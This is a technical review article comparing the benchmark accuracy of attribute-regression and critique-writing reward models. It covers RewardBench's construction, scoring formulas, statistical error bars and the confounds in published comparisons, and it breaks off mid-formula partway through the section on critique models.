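# Accuracy of critique-writing reward models and attribute-scoring reward models on reward benchmarks

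## Two kinds of reward model and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because training produces far more answers than people could read and grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained (the policy) produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N selection, the policy samples N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. In both cases, the reward model's mistakes affect the output, so users get long answers if it scores long answers too highly.

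A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number in one forward pass (one run of the network), without writing any text. An attribute regression model is a scalar reward model that predicts ratings on several named attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, which a formula combines into one score. A critique model writes an assessment in words and then gives a score or a verdict. Attribute regression models such as ArmoRM and those of the HelpSteer series led the main public benchmark in mid-2024, and critique models such as CLoud followed from August of that year. It has been hard to settle which kind ranks answers more accurately, largely because most published comparisons change several things at once.

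### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest and why that is lower than at sea level. Answer A gives about 70 °C and explains in two sentences that the air pressure there is about a third of the sea-level value. Answer B gives the same temperature and looks more thorough, but it is worse because its three-paragraph explanation wrongly attributes the lower boiling point to the cold.

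Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built an attribute regression model by adding a linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the network's internal representation at the end of the answer into five numbers, one for each attribute that human annotators had rated from 0 to 4. For the Everest answers such a model might return these (invented) values:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Combined |
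|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.88 |
| Answer B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.99 |

The last column uses the weights from Wang and colleagues: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with zero weight for complexity and verbosity. They chose these weights because this combination best separated better from worse answers on the prompts of RewardBench, and they report their accuracy on the same benchmark. The choice was therefore not independent of the test, though three weights can hardly overfit thousands of pairs by much.

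A critique model, given answer B, might write that the temperature is right, that the explanation is wrong because low pressure, not cold air, lowers the boiling point, and that the extra paragraphs only repeat the mistake, then end with 4 out of 10. For answer A it might write two approving sentences and end with 9. The ranking is the same, but here the score follows several dozen tokens of text, each requiring another forward pass, which adds time and computation. The model can work through the physics in the text before giving a score, whereas in the attribute regression model the internal representation must already reflect the error. The critique model's score can also vary randomly between runs, since a second critique of B may differ and end with 3 or 5. *IRPM* (2026), a method for training critique models that score one answer at a time, allows for this by sampling a group of scores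 for each answer and computing a confidence interval around the group's mean.

### Four choices that comparisons run together

A reward model can write text before giving a score, and its other design choices don't depend on whether it does. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) therefore treats the form of the reward and the scoring pattern as separate dimensions.

Whether a reward model writes a critique doesn't determine how many scores it gives. A critique model can rate clarity and correctness separately and add the ratings, and a scalar model can give a single score with no attributes. Papers on critique models mostly use that single-score model as their baseline. Outperforming it may be evidence about the value of critiques, but the comparison doesn't directly test attribute regression.

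Reward models also differ in whether they score answers pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score, as in the Everest example, while a pairwise model reads two answers together and picks the better one. PairRM, a small model of about 400 million parameters, scores pairwise without writing anything, although people often associate pairwise scoring with critique models. Comparing answers makes some errors easier to catch (B's cold-air story looks odd beside A's explanation), but it can introduce position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of the order in which the two appear. Pointwise scoring avoids this bias because the model sees only one answer at a time.

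The training objective is the last of the four. A Bradley-Terry model, the usual single-score scalar model, learns from pairs in which someone has marked one answer as better. The method assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

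Training then minimises the average, over all pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Wang and colleagues point out that a 4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a 2 on another. They train their own model to minimise the squared difference between predicted and human ratings for each attribute, which does set a common scale.

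Each objective needs its own kind of data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard objectives: cross-entropy for right-or-wrong labels, Bradley-Terry for preferences, and squared error for ratings. A critique model needs either example critiques or some way to reward good ones, unless its developers prompt a general language model to act as judge. Models with different designs therefore tend to differ in training data too, and often in base model. Comparing models that share training prompts and answers, and preferably the base model, removes the most obvious of these confounds, but the models still differ in computation whenever one of them writes text.

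### Pairwise accuracy

Whatever the design, researchers usually report pairwise accuracy: the share of answer pairs in which the reward model ranks the answer labelled better above the other. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of labelled pairs as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{S}}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{S}} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big),$$

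where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the lead plays no part: a correct ranking by a hair counts as much as one by a mile.

The half point for ties is a convention that some evaluations don't follow. RewardBench counts a win only if the better answer scores strictly higher, and *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) also counts a zero margin as an error. The choice makes little difference for scalar models, which rarely tie because their outputs run to many decimal places. But a pointwise critique model that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 will tie often. If it ranks 85% of pairs correctly and ties on another 10%, its accuracy is 90% with half points for ties and 85% without them.

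Accuracy is also only a proxy for how well a reward model works in use. Liu and colleagues warn that higher accuracy may not mean better results in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

### How RewardBench was built

Most of the early claims are based on RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled largely from existing test sets and described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has 2,985 items in four categories, and each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

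Chat (358 pairs) is meant to be easy. Most of its pairs contain an answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, to a prompt from the chat test AlpacaEval. The rest come from MT-Bench, another chat test, and contain two answers that GPT-4 had given very different ratings.

Chat Hard has 456 pairs: 37 from MT-Bench with close ratings and 419 from LLMBar, which is designed to test whether judges notice when an answer fails to follow the instruction. In LLMBar's largest adversarial subset, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction, so it can be fluent without doing what was asked.

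In most of the 740 Safety pairs, the correct answer is a refusal of a dangerous or offensive request. But in 250 of them the prompt only sounds dangerous and the refusal is the wrong answer, so a model that always prefers refusals does badly on those pairs.

The 1,431 Reasoning pairs include 447 on mathematics and 984 on programming. The programming pairs cover 164 tasks in each of six languages. Each contrasts working code with buggy code, which may differ by only a token or two. Each mathematics pair contrasts a human-written reference solution with a wrong solution from a version of GPT-4.

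In most subsets, Lambert and colleagues labelled each pair according to how they had constructed it, with manual checks afterwards, rather than by asking people which answer they preferred. This gives cleaner labels than ordinary preference data, but the pairs may contain superficial clues to the correct answer. The mathematics subset seems to have this problem. In the published results, a scalar model with 1.4 billion parameters ranks 95.1% of the mathematics pairs correctly, against 72.5% for GPT-4o prompted as a judge, but only 49% to 68% of the code pairs. Two other scalar models score 4.3% and 8.7% on the mathematics pairs, where random guessing would score about 50%. The most likely explanation is that human and machine solutions differ in style, and some reward models have learned to favour one style while others have learned to penalise it. Lambert and colleagues list spurious format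 correlations in the reasoning data among the benchmark's limitations.

A category's score is the share of its pairs the model ranks correctly, except in Reasoning, where mathematics and code each count for half. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the four category scores. Each pair in a small category therefore counts for more. One Chat pair changes the overall score by 0.07 points, and one code pair changes it by 0.013.

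An older version of the score added a fifth component, the "prior sets". These are test sets from four earlier preference datasets, about 17,200 pairs in all, and they entered at half weight:

$$\text{old score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

Human annotators often disagree on data like the prior sets, and models score lower on it. Haoxiang-Wang pointed out in *Separate Scores*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, that including the prior sets in the average favoured models with no prior-set result, since their average left out the hardest component. The leaderboard then switched the prior sets off by default. This matters when models are closely ranked. HelpSteer2's largest model scores 92.0 on the four categories and ArmoRM scores 90.8, a gap of 1.2 points. Under the old formula they score 89.3 and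 89.0, a gap of 0.3.

### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark is a sample. Had its authors drawn other prompts of the same kind, every model would have scored a little differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for items that are either right or wrong: with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Applied to the category scores of the HelpSteer2 model at 92.0, the formula gives:

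| | Pairs | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.8 | 1.06 | ± 2.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 87.1 | 1.57 | ± 3.1 |
| Safety | 740 | 91.5 | 1.03 | ± 2.0 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 93.7 | 0.69 | ± 1.4 |
| Overall | 2,985 | 92.0 | 0.57 | ± 1.1 |

The Reasoning row assumes equal accuracy on mathematics and code. For the overall score, the errors of the four categories combine as

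$$SE_{\text{overall}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{1.06^2 + 1.57^2 + 1.03^2 + 0.69^2} \approx 0.57.$$

Chat Hard accounts for almost half of that variance. The code pairs are also not fully independent, because the same tasks recur in six programming languages. Miller found that grouping related items nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test translated into several languages. In the worst case, where a model gets each task right in all six languages or in none, the standard error for Reasoning rises to 1.1 points, but the overall standard error rises only to 0.61, so about 0.6 is a reasonable estimate.

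If two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.8 points for scores near 92, and a gap would need to exceed 1.6 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In practice, models tend to get the same items wrong, which reduces the standard error. If their item-by-item results had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 1.1 points, which the 1.2-point gap between HelpSteer2's model and ArmoRM barely exceeds. On Chat Hard alone, the threshold is between 3 and 4.5 points.

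Item-by-item results allow a better comparison than these rules of thumb. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other does not. If model A beats model B by 14 pairs on Chat Hard, or 3 points, the test result depends on how many such pairs there are. If A alone is right on 17 pairs and B alone on 3, chance would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 1,000. With counts of 34 and 20, it would do so about 8 times in 100.

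Scores on single subsets call for even more caution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, are too narrow for small test sets. One RewardBench subset has only 28 pairs. If a model gets all 28 right, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples and extreme scores, runs from 88% to 100%.

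Error bars of this kind are uncommon in the field. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports them, at about ± 3 points for accuracies measured on roughly 1,000 pairs, but they cover only the variation from the choice of test items. A model's score would also shift if it were trained again from another random seed, and a single training run gives no estimate of that shift. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* resamples both prompts and training seeds to capture both sources of variation.

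## Late 2023 to mid-2024: attribute regression reaches the top of RewardBench

The chip company NVIDIA began its HelpSteer datasets in late 2023 because preference labels that record only which of two answers is better leave out the reason. A reward model can fit many such labels by learning that longer answers usually win. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) instead had about 200 contractors in the United States rate answers on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and kept 37,120 rated answers. Helpfulness is the overall judgment. Correctness covers omissions as well as errors, and coherence covers clarity, contradictions and repetition. Complexity measures how much expertise the language suggests, and verbosity measures how wordy the answer is.

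The contractors rated each answer separately. Four answers to a prompt therefore need four sets of ratings, while comparing every pair takes six comparisons. For eight answers, the counts are 8 and 28. Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and coherence (0.63) and weakly with complexity and verbosity (about 0.25 each). Together, these four attributes account for 73% of the variance in helpfulness.

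Wang and colleagues added a regression layer to Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta, to predict the ratings. Their training method, SteerLM, teaches a policy to write answers with requested ratings, and they used the regression model to rate its training data, not to rank answers. An earlier version of SteerLM had a language model write the ratings as text. The team switched to regression because it worked better, though they give no figures for the difference.

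### HelpSteer2 and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward

Llama 3 70B scored only 66.1 on RewardBench after Wang and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer for the HelpSteer2 paper of June 2024. A 1.4-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the chat dataset Open Assistant scored 70.0. The same Llama base model scored 88.8 after training on HelpSteer2. Both Llama runs used the same five attributes, the same settings and two passes over the data.

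HelpSteer2 is smaller than HelpSteer, with 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, whereas HelpSteer has long business tasks such as summarising a document. The answers come from several generations of models and some human writers, rather than from a single model as in HelpSteer. At least three people rated each answer instead of one, and the team discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that rise comes from the filtering itself, because the team kept the three ratings of each answer that agreed most and dropped answers on which even those differed widely.

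Two models with the same attributes, loss and base model differ by 22.7 points. Some of the gap could come from the weights that combine the attributes, if the team tuned them only for the HelpSteer2 models. Most of it must come from the data, and rating five attributes is not enough to make a good reward model.

The scorer is the linear layer from the Everest example. With $h(x,y)$ for the network's internal representation at the end of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $W_i$ for the layer's column for attribute $i$ and $a_i$ for the human rating, the predictions and the training loss are

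$$\hat a_i(x,y) = W_i^\top h(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(\hat a_i(x,y) - a_i\big)^2 .$$

A fixed weighted sum then gives the score:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\hat a_i(x,y).$$

Wang and colleagues used the three weights in the Everest example to select answers for training a policy. For the RewardBench scores, they searched for weights on all five attributes. The 70B model's weights are 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The 340B model's weights follow the same pattern, with less on helpfulness. With the 70B weights, answer A on the boiling point of water gets 7.3 and answer B gets 4.9, so A's lead grows from 1.9 to 2.4, mainly because the negative verbosity weight lowers B's score for its extra paragraphs. Five weights are too few to memorise individual pairs, but a verbosity weight can raise accuracy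 on any benchmark where right and wrong answers differ consistently in length.

Because the weights are fixed, the two formulas collapse into one:

$$R(x,y) = \Big(\sum_{i} w_i W_i\Big)^{\!\top} h(x,y).$$

The sum in brackets is a single vector. Once trained, the model therefore does the same calculation as a single-score scalar model, and the attributes can help only through their effect on $h$ during training. How much separate information they carry is also doubtful. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, so the two ratings share almost 90% of their variance. (In October 2024 the same team compared all five attributes with helpfulness alone.)

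NVIDIA added this layer to its own 340-billion-parameter base model to make Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 92.0 and took first place on the leaderboard. Its lead was largest on Chat Hard, where it scored 87.1 against 80.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model there not trained on HelpSteer2. Moving from a 70B to a 340B base model raised the score by 3.2 points overall and 6.8 on Chat Hard. The annotators couldn't judge code and the team filtered out programming prompts, yet the 70B and 340B models scored 90.7 and 93.7 on Reasoning, where code counts for half. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to spot factual errors carries over to reasoning, but the ability to recognise a bug must have come largely from pretraining.

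NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) credits the result to the base model, the data and the method together. It also makes the stronger claim that regression on several attributes separates real helpfulness from artefacts such as length better than pairwise ranking does. This is plausible, because a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse it with quality, but the report gives no figures for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same answers. NVIDIA soon moved away from pure regression. *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*, also from NVIDIA, describes a 70B successor that combines regression with Bradley-Terry training, and the models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) are Bradley-Terry and critique models.

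### How ArmoRM combines 19 ratings

A fixed weighted sum gives each attribute the same weight for every prompt, but safety should count much more for a prompt about explosives than for one about an integral. In June 2024, Wang, Xiong and colleagues made the weights depend on the prompt in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. (Haoxiang Wang leads this team, and Zhilin Wang leads the HelpSteer team.) Their model is called ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model.

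ArmoRM is built on an existing reward model, a Llama-3 8B that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained in *RLHF Workflow* as a Bradley-Terry model on ten preference datasets. ArmoRM removes the final layer, which produced the score, and freezes the rest as its backbone, so the later stages don't change how the network represents an answer.

Next comes the regression. The team collected ratings from eight datasets, about 585,000 rated answers in all, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The ratings cover 19 objectives: the five HelpSteer attributes, five from UltraFeedback (a dataset that GPT-4 rated), five on code, one on safety and three overall quality scores. Near-duplicates such as HelpSteer's and UltraFeedback's helpfulness stayed separate because different judges had applied different rules. With $f(x \oplus y)$ for the backbone's representation of the prompt followed by the answer,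 the fit is

$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top f(x \oplus y) - a \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the vector of ratings. Most answers have ratings on only a few objectives, and the loss skips the missing ones. Since only $W$ changes, this is ordinary linear regression, and the team ran it on a CPU.

The predicted ratings mostly rise with verbosity, so any average of them would favour long answers. The team corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity:

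$$\tilde a_i = \hat a_i - \lambda_i\,\hat a_{\text{verbosity}} .$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose $\lambda$ for helpfulness is 0.4 (an invented value). A long answer with helpfulness 0.80 and verbosity 0.9 drops to 0.44, while a short answer with helpfulness 0.70 and verbosity 0.3 drops only to 0.58, so the short answer now scores higher.

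A gating network then sets the weights. It is a small network with three hidden layers that takes the backbone's representation of the prompt alone, $f(x)$, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\tilde a_i(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1 .$$

For example, with two objectives and no verbosity correction, answer A might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

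| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 | 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82 |

If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, A's lead is $0.3w - 0.6(1-w)$, which is positive when $w$ exceeds two thirds. Both answers always get the same weights, because the gate's input doesn't include the answers.

Nobody labelled the right weights for any prompt, so the gate learns them from preferences, on about a million pairs from ten datasets. With the backbone and the regression layer fixed, training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

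$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big]\Big).$$

If a pair's label prefers B, the loss falls when the gate shifts weight from helpfulness, where B trails by 0.3, to safety, where B leads by 0.6. The scale factor $\beta$, which starts at 100 and is also learned, matters because averages of ratings between 0 and 1 lie close together. For a lead of 0.02, the loss is 0.68 without scaling, barely below the loss for a tie, and 0.13 with $\beta$ at 100.

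ArmoRM uses both training objectives, squared error for the attributes and Bradley-Terry for the weights. The gate takes little compute to train. Llama-3 8B represents an answer with 4,096 numbers, so the gate has about six million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the backbone, and it was trained on a single graphics card.

### The June 2024 results

Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported the older RewardBench score, which gives the prior sets half weight. The last column below excludes them.

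| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets | Score with prior sets | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| HelpSteer2 model (70B) | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| Pairwise model from Dong and colleagues (8B) | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 87.1 |
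| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model, source of ArmoRM's backbone (8B) | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

ArmoRM trails Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a model about 40 times its size, by 1.2 points on the four main categories, but by only 0.3 on the older score, which also counts the prior sets at half weight. Summed over the four categories, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward leads by 4.9 points, and ArmoRM's 6.9-point lead on the prior sets offsets 3.45 of these after weighting. ArmoRM had an advantage on the prior sets because its backbone and gate had both been trained on HH-RLHF and SHP, two preference collections whose test portions supply part of those sets. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had been trained on neither. The 1.2-point gap is therefore the fairer figure, since the smaller one partly reflects ArmoRM's familiarity with the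 test data.

Later tables often list ArmoRM at 90.4, but the June results give 89.0 or 90.8, depending on how the prior sets are treated. The category scores listed with the 90.4 differ from the June ones only in Safety, which is 90.5 instead of 92.2, and the mean of 96.9, 76.8, 90.5 and 97.3 is 90.4. The model had not changed, so the most likely cause is a change in how the leaderboard scores Safety. Comparing a 90.8 for ArmoRM from one paper with another model's score from a later leaderboard could therefore introduce an error of 0.4 points.

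GPT-4 Turbo is the closest to a critique model in the table. It is a general model that writes a short explanation before its verdict when prompted to judge. ArmoRM beats it by 4.9 points when the prior sets are excluded. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to write feedback and then judge, scored 75.3 on the four main categories. Attribute regression was therefore well ahead on this benchmark in mid-2024, but neither comparison controls for training data, base model or computation, and GPT-4 Turbo was not trained specifically to rank answers.

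### Whether the attributes caused ArmoRM's gain

ArmoRM beats the Bradley-Terry model that supplies its backbone by 5.4 points on the older score and by 6.1 without the prior sets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that the objectives and the gate work. Because the backbone is frozen, both models start from the same representation of each answer, so a better base model can't explain the gain. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies that representation by one fixed vector, while ArmoRM multiplies it by a vector that the gate assembles for each prompt.

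The training data are another matter. These are the datasets behind each part, in thousands of pairs or rated answers:

| Dataset | Bradley-Terry backbone (pairs) | ArmoRM's 19 objectives (rated answers) | ArmoRM's gate (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340 | 240 | 340 |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | – | 157 |
| SHP | 93 | – | 93 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| HelpSteer | 37 | 35 | 37 |
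| PKU-SafeRLHF | 27 | – | about 27 |
| Capybara | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenOrca | 7 | 13 | – |
| Argilla-Math | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UltraInteract | 162 | – | – |
| BeaverTails | – | 30 | – |
| Prometheus | – | 200 | – |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 200 |
| PRM-Phase-2 | – | – | 80 |

ArmoRM keeps what its backbone learned from the first column and adds the other two. Four sources are new: BeaverTails, with safety labels; Prometheus and Prometheus 2, with answers judged against written criteria; and PRM-Phase-2, with graded solutions to math problems. Even on the shared datasets, the backbone was trained only on which answer was better, not on the ratings behind the preference.

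The gain is uneven across categories. ArmoRM is 11.7 points ahead on Chat Hard, 10.9 on Reasoning and 4.4 on Safety. But it is 2.5 points behind on Chat, where it makes about nine more errors in 358 pairs.

ArmoRM's gain on Reasoning has good explanations that don't involve attributes. Its gate was trained on PRM-Phase-2, which is part of PRM800K, and Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench's mathematics pairs from PRM800K's test problems. Even if no problem appears in both, the material is of the same kind. The pairwise model in the June table also improves on Reasoning without attribute ratings. It reads two answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Dong and colleagues trained it from the same Llama-3 8B checkpoint and on the same ten datasets as the Bradley-Terry model. It scores 94.7 on Reasoning against the Bradley-Terry model's 86.4, a gain of 8.3 points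 compared with ArmoRM's 10.9.

Chat Hard provides better evidence that the attributes help. The gain of 11.7 points on 456 pairs is far outside chance, while the pairwise model gains only 0.7. The HelpSteer2 models are also strong there. Both families use ratings and explicitly deduct for verbosity, which should help on pairs where the wrong answer is fluent and detailed but answers a different question. However, Dong and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.06 between their Bradley-Terry model's scores and answer length, so the backbone had little length bias left to correct. The two Prometheus datasets could instead explain the gain, since judging an answer against written criteria resembles checking whether it follows an instruction. The first HelpSteer model also scored just 59.7 on Chat Hard, despite using all five attributes.

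The prior sets are the closest thing to a comparison on familiar data, because both models had trained on HH-RLHF and SHP. ArmoRM scores 74.3 on them and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9. If predicting attributes made a reward model generally better at ranking, ArmoRM should score higher than the Bradley-Terry model here. But there may have been little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues note that on several of these sets, models don't get past 70% even after training on the matching data, which suggests errors in the labels.

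It is also unclear whether the gate weights the attributes according to what they are supposed to measure. ArmoRM's documentation page lists the three largest coefficients for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful": code complexity at 0.199, verbosity at −0.109 and instruction-following at 0.079. Code complexity has no obvious bearing on synonyms. One example proves little, but we would expect this result if the gate combines the 19 objectives, as directions in the backbone's representation, in whatever way separates good answers from bad, regardless of their names. In that case 19 other directions might have worked as well, and ArmoRM's accuracy would be due to the prompt-dependent weights and the million training pairs.

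Training a network of the gate's size on the same frozen representations and the same million pairs, but without ratings, could have separated these explanations. This control would have taken very little compute because the team had already saved the representations to disk. The ArmoRM paper doesn't report it, nor does it report a run with fixed weights on the 19 objectives or one without the verbosity correction. Its 5.4-point gain is therefore the joint effect of the ratings, the gate, the correction and the new data. Chat Hard is the only category where there is much reason to suspect that the ratings produced a large share of the gain.

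## August to November 2024: models that write a critique before scoring

Attribute ratings change what a reward model learns, but not how much computation it can do before scoring. ArmoRM and the HelpSteer2 models still score an answer after one forward pass, in which the input goes through a fixed number of layers. In August 2024, Ankner, Paul and colleagues proposed in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that this limits accuracy, because the model has to do all its reasoning about an answer in that one pass. For example, to check a solution with six dependent steps, the model must work out step two before it can judge step three, and it may run out of layers. A model that writes can put each intermediate result into text and use it in later passes, so a longer text allows more computation.

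If writing a critique first makes scoring more accurate, a model that writes one should beat a model that doesn't when both have the same base model and training data. Its lead should be largest where judgment takes several steps. Four teams tested versions of this idea between August and November 2024. Their trained baselines are Bradley-Terry models, other pairwise models or right-or-wrong classifiers, none of which predicts attributes.

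Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues had already shown in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (May 2024) that it matters which model writes the critique. They appended an outside language model's critique to each answer and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text, using 5,000 human preference pairs. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, the RewardBench averages of three base models rose from 49.7 to 58.0, from 56.5 to 68.0 and from 69.5 to 70.4. For the third and strongest base model, critiques from each of the five other models tested lowered the average by about 4 to 8 points. Most of these reward models did worse than chance on Chat, the easiest category, so the absolute scores mean little. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques also add its knowledge to every test item, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model gains from writing the critique itself.

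### Scoring by the probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without a separate scoring layer. They fine-tuned a language model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the version that reasons, the model first writes a step-by-step check $v$ of the answer. With voting, it samples $K$ checks and averages the probabilities:

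$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(k)}\big), \qquad v^{(k)} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y).$$

They used 32 checks unless otherwise stated. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution misses the word "each" and gives a total of $8. A classifier scores it 0.999. The written check exposes the error by calculating the correct price, $16, and the averaged score is 0.0015.

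The training data contain checks of right and wrong solutions. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks with a correct solution to refer to, and the team discarded most checks that reached the wrong verdict. Filtering by verdict alone would have kept some checks with bad reasoning, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. The team also trained the model to write correct solutions, at a lower weight, which made it better at checking.

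The main baseline is a right-or-wrong classifier built on the same Gemma models, and the tests are word puzzles and mathematics, not RewardBench. Scoring by the probability of "Yes" without a written check does about as well as the classifier or slightly better. Changing the form of the score therefore adds little, and most of the gain comes from the written checks and the voting. After training on GSM8K alone, the reasoning version raised best-of-32 results over the classifier from 53.0% to 56.1% on college mathematics and from 50.0% to 53.5% on abstract algebra. The larger rise for algebra in the abstract, from 37.9% to 53.5%, is measured against the generator with no verifier. Both tests come from MMLU and have about 100 questions each, so the reasoning version leads the classifier by three or four questions on each.

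On MATH, a set of competition problems, Zhang and colleagues matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. This doesn't necessarily take less computation, because checking five solutions 32 times each requires 160 written checks, while the classifier needs 32 forward passes. But on college mathematics, even one check per solution could beat the classifier, so voting doesn't explain the whole advantage.

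### Training on successful and failed reasoning

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) moved from mathematics to general preferences. Its model reads two answers, reasons in writing and names the better one. The team sampled the model's reasoning and verdicts on labelled pairs, trained it on the reasoning whose verdict matched the label, and repeated the process with the improved model. All the models in the paper start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use the same preference data.

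On UltraFeedback, training on successful reasoning alone achieved nothing. The model agreed with 67.4% of held-out labels, against 67.75% for the untrained model with a similar prompt. The version that worked also learns from failures. For each pair it takes one line of reasoning $v_w$ with the right verdict $I_w$ and one, $v_l$, with the wrong verdict $I_l$, and minimises

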